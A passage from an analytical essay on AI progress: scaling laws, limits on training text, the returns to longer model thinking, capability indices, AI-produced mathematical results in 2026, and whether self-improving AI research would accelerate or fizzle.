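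The 2020 paper also advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned this advice in 2022, after training more than 400 models. They gave model size and data separate terms:

loss = *E* + *P*/*N*^*a* + *Q*/*D*^*b*

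Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because a writer's next word can't be predicted with certainty. The other two terms are penalties for too small a model and too little text. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reconstructed the paper's data from one of its graphs and found that the published constants didn't fit the data. Hoffmann's team had stopped its fitting procedure too early. The corrected values are roughly *E* = 1.82, *P* = 482, *Q* = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37.

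The formula explains why DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed its earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and took about the same compute to train.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Loss above the floor | 0.18 | 0.16 |

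It also implies that if Chinchilla's developers could buy unlimited compute but no more text, even an infinitely large model would remove only the part of the loss caused by limited model size, which is about half of the loss above the floor. To remove more, they would need more or better text.

Returns to compute look fairly respectable if one subtracts the floor of 1.82 from the loss first, and dismal otherwise. Chinchilla's total loss is about 1.97, so no amount of extra compute could halve it. If developers divide extra compute evenly between model size and data, a tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and about a fiftyfold increase halves it.

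Both laws are now partly out of date. They describe models that finished learning when pre-training ended, and they show how to get the lowest loss for a given training budget. Developers now also care about the cost of running a model, so they make models smaller than Hoffmann's rule implies and train them on more text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, put the excess at up to a hundredfold for the leading models. Much of a model's ability also comes from training after pre-training, which the loss doesn't measure.

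### How fast compute and text have grown

Developers published their training compute for some of the models below, and Epoch AI estimated it for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 300 billion |
| DeepMind's Chinchilla | 2022 | 6 × 10²³ | 1.4 trillion |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | undisclosed |
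| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 15 trillion |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | undisclosed |

Training compute grew about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little more than fourfold a year. Training text grew more slowly, at about 2.6-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3.

People don't write nearly fast enough to keep up with the growth in training data. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the world's usable public text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it by some time between 2026 and 2032. A rough calculation gives a date in the same range. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) goes into data, the amount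 of text has to grow by a factor of 2.1 a year, which would take Llama's 15 trillion tokens to 300 trillion by 2028. Patel and Han already speak of hundreds of trillions of tokens for the largest models.

Villalobos's team had warned in 2022 that high-quality text would probably run out by 2026, but later postponed the date, partly because developers had learned to make good use of ordinary web pages. Developers can also reuse text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, but further passes soon added very little benefit.

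Better selection of training text can matter more than quantity. Patel and Han took the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using combinations of them. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, about 9 billion tokens. Later collections started from copies of the whole web, and some used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

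Their models used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. Patel and Han give reasons to think it won't fully carry over. A small model has little capacity and has to learn from the best pages, while a large one can also benefit from a lot of mediocre text. They also note that many design improvements of the period did little for efficiency at small scale but kept large training runs from breaking down.

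### Data that models make for themselves

Models can write training text for other models, called synthetic data, but errors may accumulate. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The later models lost the rarer features of the original text and eventually produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this collapse didn't happen when developers kept the human text and added the synthetic text to it. Patel and Han are sure that the leading companies use synthetic data widely, but they did not test how far it can stretch a limited supply of human text. If it can't stretch that supply far, they expect the main source of progress in pre-training to stall.

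Reinforcement learning depends less on human writing. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the successful approaches more likely. The new information comes from the checks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, by playing against itself without studying any human games. This is the current method closest to reinvested thinking, because the model learns from its own work. It works best where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply to questions such as which research project is worth starting.

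Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much this later training can add. They use Anthropic's own index of general ability, which combines many tests into one score. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the scores for the Claude models and GPT-4.5, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports those for GPT-4o and o3.

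| Models compared | Pre-training loss | Scores on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | nearly identical | 130, 133, 140 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | roughly the same | 127, 149 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | better for GPT-4.5 | 137, 149 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 points with almost no improvement in loss, the quantity that scaling laws predict. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, but OpenAI also designed o3 to think for longer before answering, and the evaluators didn't test every model under the same settings.

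### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also weakens the link between compute and ability. It reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world when they appeared. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, credits fast algorithmic progress, which he thinks has contributed more to the growth of ability in recent years than compute has.

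If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is right, some of these models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute that xAI had used a year earlier. They used at most about five times as much compute as GPT-4. Under the 2020 scaling law, five times the compute lowers the loss by less than 8 per cent, so extra compute can explain only a small part of the improvement from a model of early 2023 to one of 2026.

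According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic hasn't simply moved the compute to a later stage of training. But "most" allows exceptions, and a commenter in the same discussion points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish, Kaplan's colleague and co-author on the 2020 law, expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't become much larger.

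### A common scale for ability

Claims that ability grows steadily or speeds up need a scale that lasts. A single test doesn't, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by joining many tests together, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model an ability *c* and each test a difficulty *d*, both on the same scale, and assumes that

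expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

where *s* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models can get comparable scores without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together. The method assumes nothing about how ability grows with time or compute.

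On a test with a difficulty of 150 and an *s* of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50 per cent, and models at 160, 170 and 180 score 73, 88 and 95 per cent. Each ten-point step in ability adds less to the test score than the last, but multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, about 2.7. An ECI score therefore behaves like a logarithm of the odds of success.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI analysis from September 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. A year later Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it. That 20-point rise in a year is faster than the trend, though Gemini's true score could have been anywhere from 151.5 to 158.4.

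Before 2024 the best score rose only about half as fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* first placed the change in April 2024 and found a smaller acceleration in a different measure that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of ability and checked which better predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

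A trend can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Many people credit this second speedup to AI systems that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. In that case, each company's pace would have risen once and then held steady. With so few models, it is hard to rule out either explanation.

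### A sudden fall in the loss

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI consists mostly of ways to harness a very good predictor of text, and that companies should therefore track how well their models predict. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own computer code. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by 0.022 a year. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, that from February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. But the ECI shows no comparable jump.

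OpenAI may simply have been catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and then applied two years of research and spare computing power within a few months. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve is a delayed gain that will soon run out. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

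METR's researchers suggest another reason for the mismatch between the loss and the ECI, according to the Swedish site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models may differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. If so, two models with the same loss could have quite different abilities, and a fall in loss needn't bring a matching rise in test scores.

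### Straight lines and curves

Ord's point about chess ratings also applies to the ECI, since both are logarithms of odds. At 14 points a year and an *s* of 0.1, the odds of a right answer on a given test multiply by about four every year. The growth is therefore linear in ECI points and exponential in odds.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can settle the matter. We have no unit of AI ability like the degree Celsius, which always stands for the same amount of extra heat. Every available measure tracks something related to ability and may exaggerate or understate how much ability has improved. Lewis concludes that statements such as "AI is improving exponentially" or "this model was a small step" have no firm meaning.

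METR's time horizon has this problem too, even though its unit is human time. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that an AI system completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A system's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Rapid growth up to 30 minutes would look like an acceleration even if nothing about the research had changed.

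Lewis's conclusion is too strong for some purposes, though. Stretching a scale can straighten any single curve, but not always two at once. If OpenAI's pace doubled at one ECI score and Anthropic's doubled a year later at a higher score, no relabelling of the scale would make both histories straight lines, because removing the bend in one would put a new bend in the other. So at least one company's pace must have changed on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, although the choice of scale can still affect whether the change looks like a speed-up or a slowdown.

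The useful scale for the feedback loop is how much AI research a system can do. This measure depends much less on the choice of unit, because the loop runs on research output. The fizzle argument depends on how gains on the ECI, or improvements in the loss, translate into research output.

### When logarithmic returns still allow acceleration

Suppose that ability really does rise with the logarithm of compute, so that ten times the compute adds ten points. Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips, so the relevant quantity is effective compute, the physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose also that each point multiplies research output by a fixed factor *m*. Then ten times the effective compute multiplies research output by *m*^10, and

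research output ∝ (effective compute)^*x*, where *x* = 10 × log₁₀(*m*).

The logarithm cancels out because multiplying compute adds points, and each added point multiplies research by a fixed factor.

With a fixed number of chips, progress then accelerates if *x* is larger than β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table uses an invented β of 0.5 and assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research output.

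| Extra research output from each point | From ten points | *x* | Time for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 times | 0.21 | 22% longer than the last |
| 10% | 2.6 times | 0.41 | 6% longer |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 0.79 | 18% shorter |
| 30% | 13.8 times | 1.14 | 36% shorter |

All four rows have the same logarithmic returns in score, but self-improvement fades in the first two and accelerates in the last two. Cunningham and colleagues make this calculation with real data on the ECI and estimate a break-even value of about 15 per cent a point. They think current systems haven't reached it.

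Yudkowsky's nested logarithms give a different result when the units are correct. If each of the 13.8 points gained in the first round made the work 10 per cent more productive, the system would have the equivalent of 3.7 million units for the next round.

The fizzle could still happen. Points might add to research output rather than multiply it, so a model 50 points higher might do only a few more useful things a day. Or *m* might fall as scores rise, perhaps because the remaining obstacles to research have little to do with what the tests measure. The logarithmic record can neither support nor rule out these possibilities, because it covers only test scores.

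There is some reason to expect equal reductions in loss to differ in value. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction to OpenAI's loss curve, which was that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A model may need only a slightly lower loss to prove an unsolved theorem than to solve a hard exercise, but only the proof would be new research. Even if we knew the loss of every future model in advance, we still couldn't say when a model would begin to help design its successor.

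### Returns to compute and returns to thinking

In most of the historical record, companies bought more chips, hired more researchers and collected more text in the same years. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. This is equally consistent with compute driving progress and with algorithms driving it, provided that algorithms also improved at a constant rate. When two inputs rise together so smoothly, the data can't show how much each contributed. Whitfill and colleagues assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out an intelligence explosion through software alone, so their forecasts are not evidence against one.

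Other sources divide the credit for progress, and most now give algorithms the larger share. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on an online forum, suggests perhaps 60 to 80 per cent. Kaplan's figures are better evidence because they come from inside a company and involve frontier models whose training compute stayed modest. They make it hard to argue that progress must stop when training runs can no longer grow.

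The records of training compute and data don't show that thinking produced the better algorithms. Anthropic's researchers also had more chips for experiments each year, and a discovery that took a thousand trial runs may have depended more on the number of trials than on the skill of the person who planned them. To measure the return to thinking, a company would have to add researchers or faster AI systems while keeping computing power for experiments fixed. From 2019 to 2025, the whole industry expanded everything at once.

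Extra thinking may help most with data selection. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who has pointed out that many past improvements in training text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by changing the mixture, training a small model, and seeing whether it does better. An AI system could run that cycle day and night, although it would still have to wait for each small model to finish training.

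## What does it buy to let a model think longer?

Researchers can test the returns to thinking most directly by varying inference compute, because everything else can stay the same. They can give a model the same question and a hundred times as much compute without changing its weights. In most such tests, each tenfold increase in compute raises the score by a similar number of points, until the gains stop. The size of the gains and the point where they stop vary widely between models and tasks.

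### Ways to spend it

| Method | How it works | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The model writes more steps, each building on earlier ones | Serial depth |
| Many attempts | Copies work independently, and a vote or a checker picks the answer | Parallel copies |
| Search | The system tries several next steps, scores them, and continues from the best | Both |
| Teams of agents | Agents divide the task and pass on their results | Mostly parallel copies, with some depth when one agent builds on another's work |

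On hard problems, taking a vote among a model's answers works much less well than using a checker to test them. Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a model usually makes the same mistake, taking a thousand votes makes that mistake more certain to win. With a checker, such as a program that tests computer code, one correct attempt is enough. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and is nearly certain of one in 1,000.

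Checking helps even more when the model can do it partway through a problem. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. If it can check each step before going on, it needs about a hundred tries at single steps, compared with about ten billion complete attempts if it can check only the finished solution.

### Chess, Go and Hex

Game programs provided the first measurements. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, played versions of it that searched to different depths against one another. Searching one half-move deeper added roughly 200 rating points and required examining five or six times as many positions. That is about 80 points per doubling of search, enough for the deeper searcher to score 61 per cent against an otherwise equal opponent. Later programs have typically gained 50 to 100 points per doubling at fast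 time limits and less at slow ones, partly because strong programs draw so many of their games.

Search made DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) much better at Go. Its rating was 3,055 when its network chose moves without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it searched.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far longer thinking can replace training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks through self-play, then varied how many positions some of them searched before each move, from 1 to 512. More search raised a network's rating slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to the early part of one of these S-shaped curves and predicted the rest accurately.

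Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Jones points out that if each player instead drew random numbers and the highest number won, a player with twice as many draws would also win two times in three. Extra compute in Hex may simply give a player more strategies to pick from, though Jones allows that the match may be a coincidence.

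Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search a player needed to play at the same level by a factor of about 15. Together, the two figures imply that searching ten times as much adds roughly 425 points on the steep part of the curve.

If this exchange rate held for a language model, longer thinking would be better value than more training for rare, valuable questions. Take a model that cost $100 million to train and charges $1 an answer. Training it ten times as much would cost another $900 million. Letting it think fifteen times as long would instead add $14 to each answer, which is cheaper for anyone who needs fewer than about 64 million answers. A popular chatbot would pass that number within days, but a laboratory with a thousand hard questions would pay only an extra $14,000. An AI company could therefore have roughly its next model's ability for its own research before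 training that model, though its chips would run only a fifteenth as many copies.

The rate varies between games. Noam Brown, who built champion poker programs before joining OpenAI, has said that letting one of them think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

### Models that learned to use the time

Early language models made poor use of extra thinking. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed a large model called PaLM some worked examples, which led it to write out its steps before answering. Its score on school word problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. Small models gained nothing, because they wrote fluent steps that didn't follow from one another.

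OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out in September 2024 and could detect its mistakes and try another approach. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school pupils.

| Model and method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, vote among 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 attempts as picked by a scoring model | 93% |

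Moving from GPT-4o to o1 added 62 points, and a thousandfold increase in attempts added 19. The first gain came from both better training and longer thinking, since o1 writes far more before answering. OpenAI reported that large-scale reinforcement learning for o1's successor, o3, also followed the pattern "more compute = better performance". On the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, o3 scored 76 per cent with 6 attempts at each puzzle and 88 per cent with 1,024, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase in attempts.

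### The price of each tenfold increase

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on 300 real bugs from open-source software, with up to 250 attempts at each. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with a single attempt, and produced at least one correct fix for 56 per cent with 250 attempts. Between these two points, the share fixed rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts fixes about 50 more bugs.

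| Attempts at each bug | Bugs fixed | Extra attempts for each extra bug fixed | Cost of each extra fix at 10 cents an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | – | – |
| 10 | 98 | 54 | $5.40 |
| 100 | 148 | 540 | $54 |
| 250 | 168 | 2,250 | $225 |

Every tenfold increase adds the same number of fixes, so each added fix costs ten times as much as before. This is the logarithmic return behind Yudkowsky's "fizzle", but the extra thinking can still be worth paying for. A programmer might need several hours to fix one of these bugs, and $54 is cheap for that much skilled work. Extra thinking becomes a bad deal only when the next fix costs more than it is worth, or more than getting it another way. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 per cent, so many attempts by this model beat one attempt by a stronger system.

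The curve counts a bug as fixed if any attempt passes the tests, so it assumes that tests exist. On mathematics problems where the model had no checker, Brown and colleagues found that choosing answers by vote or with a scoring model stopped giving better results after a few hundred attempts. Correct answers kept turning up among the attempts, but the system couldn't identify them.

### One long attempt or many short ones

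In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues used competition mathematics to compare revising an answer with starting afresh. The model did best on easy questions when it revised one answer repeatedly. Harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and fresh starts, presumably because the first attempt could take the wrong approach. Choosing the method to suit each question matched the results of picking the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. With extra thinking, a small model could beat one 14 times larger, but only on questions the small model already sometimes got right. On the hardest questions, the larger model was the better use of compute.

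Two studies from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In *The Sequential Edge*, Aman Sharma and Paras Chopra gave five models the same number of tokens to use either on attempts that built on earlier ones or on independent attempts followed by a vote. Building on earlier attempts did better in 95.6 per cent of the comparisons. In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Soumya Suvra Ghosal and colleagues found that independent attempts were up to 20 per cent more accurate with the same number of tokens.

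Part of the reason may be how Ghosal's team lengthened the reasoning. They added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish, which made it continue past the point where it had been trained to stop. Scores rose at first and then fell. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had used the same trick in *s1* (2025) to raise a model's AIME score from 50 to 57 per cent before the gains levelled off. A model that starts a new attempt with its old ones in view has something to improve on, whereas a model made to continue after it has finished may only abandon a correct answer.

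For some problems, many short lines of reasoning are not a practical substitute for one long one. Parsa Mirtaheri and colleagues proved this in 2025 for the task of determining whether two points in a network are connected. In some cases, it takes exponentially many short lines of reasoning to match a single long one.

Comparisons at equal cost also leave out elapsed time. A hundred attempts run in parallel take no longer than one, while a chain of reasoning a hundred times longer takes a hundred times as long to finish unless the model also runs faster. A company that wants to shorten the time between one AI system and the next may therefore prefer parallel attempts even where they use compute less efficiently.

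### More thinking, worse answers

Longer reasoning can lower a model's score, as Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues showed in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). One question was how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and there is a 61 per cent probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. The answer is two, but the longer Claude models reasoned, the more they tried to use the 61 per cent. OpenAI's models were better at ignoring such distractions, but when a question resembled a famous puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's solution even if it didn't fit. These models are now more than a year old, and the questions were designed to make them fail.

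For many ordinary questions, extra reasoning makes little difference. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Zayne Sprague and colleagues, 2024) found large gains from written reasoning in mathematics and logic and almost none elsewhere. On a broad exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, up to 95 per cent of the total gain came from questions that contained an equals sign. The models tested weren't trained the way o1 was, so later models may benefit on a wider range of questions, but reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

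### Four thousand open problems

Mathematical research needs almost nothing except thought, so it should show what extra thinking can do on its own. In the second half of 2026, AI systems began to solve large numbers of famous open problems.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a first batch of ten results by an early version of its GPT-6 Astra model and put the cost of the tokens that found them at roughly $2,000. In a post with the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. A comment on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the problems OpenAI tried, and noted that it had failed on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize.

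In September OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite after a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on it in parallel, using a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*). They took 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens (figures quoted by Willison, 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). At GPT-6 Astra's public prices, that many tokens would cost $6.5 million.

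The October release finally reported failures as well as successes. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published solutions or progress on 372, about 9 per cent. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

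*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about eleven times that, or $1,100 to $11,000. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

The most famous result in the release concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Mathematicians already knew that the zeros lie in a strip around the line, but nobody had proved that they stay a fixed distance from the strip's edges. The model ruled out a quarter of the strip's width, an eighth on each side. Leech and colleagues suspect that this took far more than three hours of compute, since OpenAI says it didn't come from the standard procedure.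 On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the full hypothesis (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Most of the AI results were general proofs, which suggests that AI systems are not mainly good at finding counterexamples. Counterexamples make up only about a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues find a similar share, 78 of 372, in the October release. One counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about all numbers, and a computer can look for it by trying vast numbers of candidates, each of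 which takes little computation to check. General proofs are much harder to reach this way.

### How much of this was longer thinking?

Most of the improvement probably came from better models, not longer thinking. For a few hundred dollars, anybody could have bought as many tokens from the models of 2025 as ChatGPT Pro used in its three hours of thinking, and mathematicians and AI companies had good reason to try. Those models solved few open problems of this importance. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with known answers, GPT-5 Pro held the record in October 2025 at 13 per cent, although OpenAI had built it to think at length. OpenAI now reports 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

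It is harder to tell how much of the Navier–Stokes proof came from longer thinking. The proof took between 6,500 and 130,000 times as many tokens as an average October result, so thinking clearly mattered. But OpenAI had changed the model as well as the budget since its failed attempts on the Millennium problems, and it said that a "step change" in the new model's performance was one reason for trying again. The other reason was a rumour that somebody had already solved two of the problems, and even a rumour helps a company judge where a large budget is likely to succeed.

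The Decoder describes an earlier comparison with the same flaw. An internal OpenAI model that could reason for hours found the best possible solution, while GPT-5 Pro, limited to about 20 minutes, did not. The internal model may also have been more capable, apart from having more time.

When answers can be checked reliably, a larger thinking budget can substitute for a better model. Suppose a model has one chance in a million of proving a theorem on each attempt. Running it a million times gives a 63 per cent chance of a proof. A better model with one chance in a thousand needs only a thousand attempts to do as well, so the improvement has the same effect as a thousandfold increase in thinking. Each better model therefore also achieves much more with the same budget. But more attempts don't help if the model has no chance of success because it never produces the necessary idea.

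OpenAI could separate the two effects by running its 2025 models on the same 4,000 problems with ten, a hundred and a thousand times the budget. It has not published such results, or shown how many of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems the new model would solve if it thought for thirty hours instead of three.

### Research without a proof checker

A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and often a computer can check it instead. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the October problems came with a complete computer-checked proof in Lean. Checking still mattered after publication, when OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired fourteen others. Other problems are even simpler to check, such as Epoch AI's collection of unsolved problems, for which it has written programs that check answers.

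Most scientific ideas need an experiment, which adds to the cost of each attempt. Suppose an AI system's research ideas succeeded as often as its attempts in the October run, about one in eleven, and each idea needed a trial training run costing $10,000. Each success would then cost about $110,000 in experiments, at least ten times as much as the thinking, so cheaper thinking would hardly change the total. The total would fall much more if better thinking helped the system find a successful idea in three trials instead of eleven.

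Successes so far are mostly in fields where answers are easy to check. The Decoder notes that most of the examples in OpenAI's account of GPT-5's scientific work came from mathematics, theoretical physics and algorithms, and only a few from immunology.

Some direct evidence comes from AI research, though from old models. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster or training a better small model. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the people, but the people gained much more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. Agents have since learned to work productively for days, at least on formal proofs, so the comparison might turn out very differently now.

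A proven improvement can be too small to matter in practice. One of the October results is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use in everything from phones to medical scanners. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes the gain as reducing an exponent from 1 to 0.9999999999999. For a billion data points, that change alone would save less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he has no doubt that people who understood the ideas would find some. AI developers need methods that save real computing time, and a proof can't establish that a method does.

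Some ideas in AI research can be tested quickly. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and other software measures how well they run, made one calculation in the training of Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. The system could try thousands of variants because each test was quick. A new training method has no equivalent test, because a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and researchers can't tell until the large one has trained for weeks.

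## Do ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows?

Most fields of research get harder as they advance, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Critics of the intelligence explosion conclude that extra thinking power will mostly go into keeping progress at its old pace. In the Jones equation, they expect β to be larger than λ, so that *r* is below 1 even when machines do all the work.

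There is strong evidence that research gets harder, but this objection to an intelligence explosion holds only if the difficulty grows faster than efficiency gains enlarge the AI workforce.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption field by field. They divided each field's growth rate by its number of researchers and called the result research productivity. Companies report what they spend on research more often than how many researchers they employ, so the economists divided spending by the average pay of graduates to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

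Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip equipment. That spending could have hired 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, yet a doubling still took about two years. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The factor ranges from 8 to 26, depending on which companies they include.

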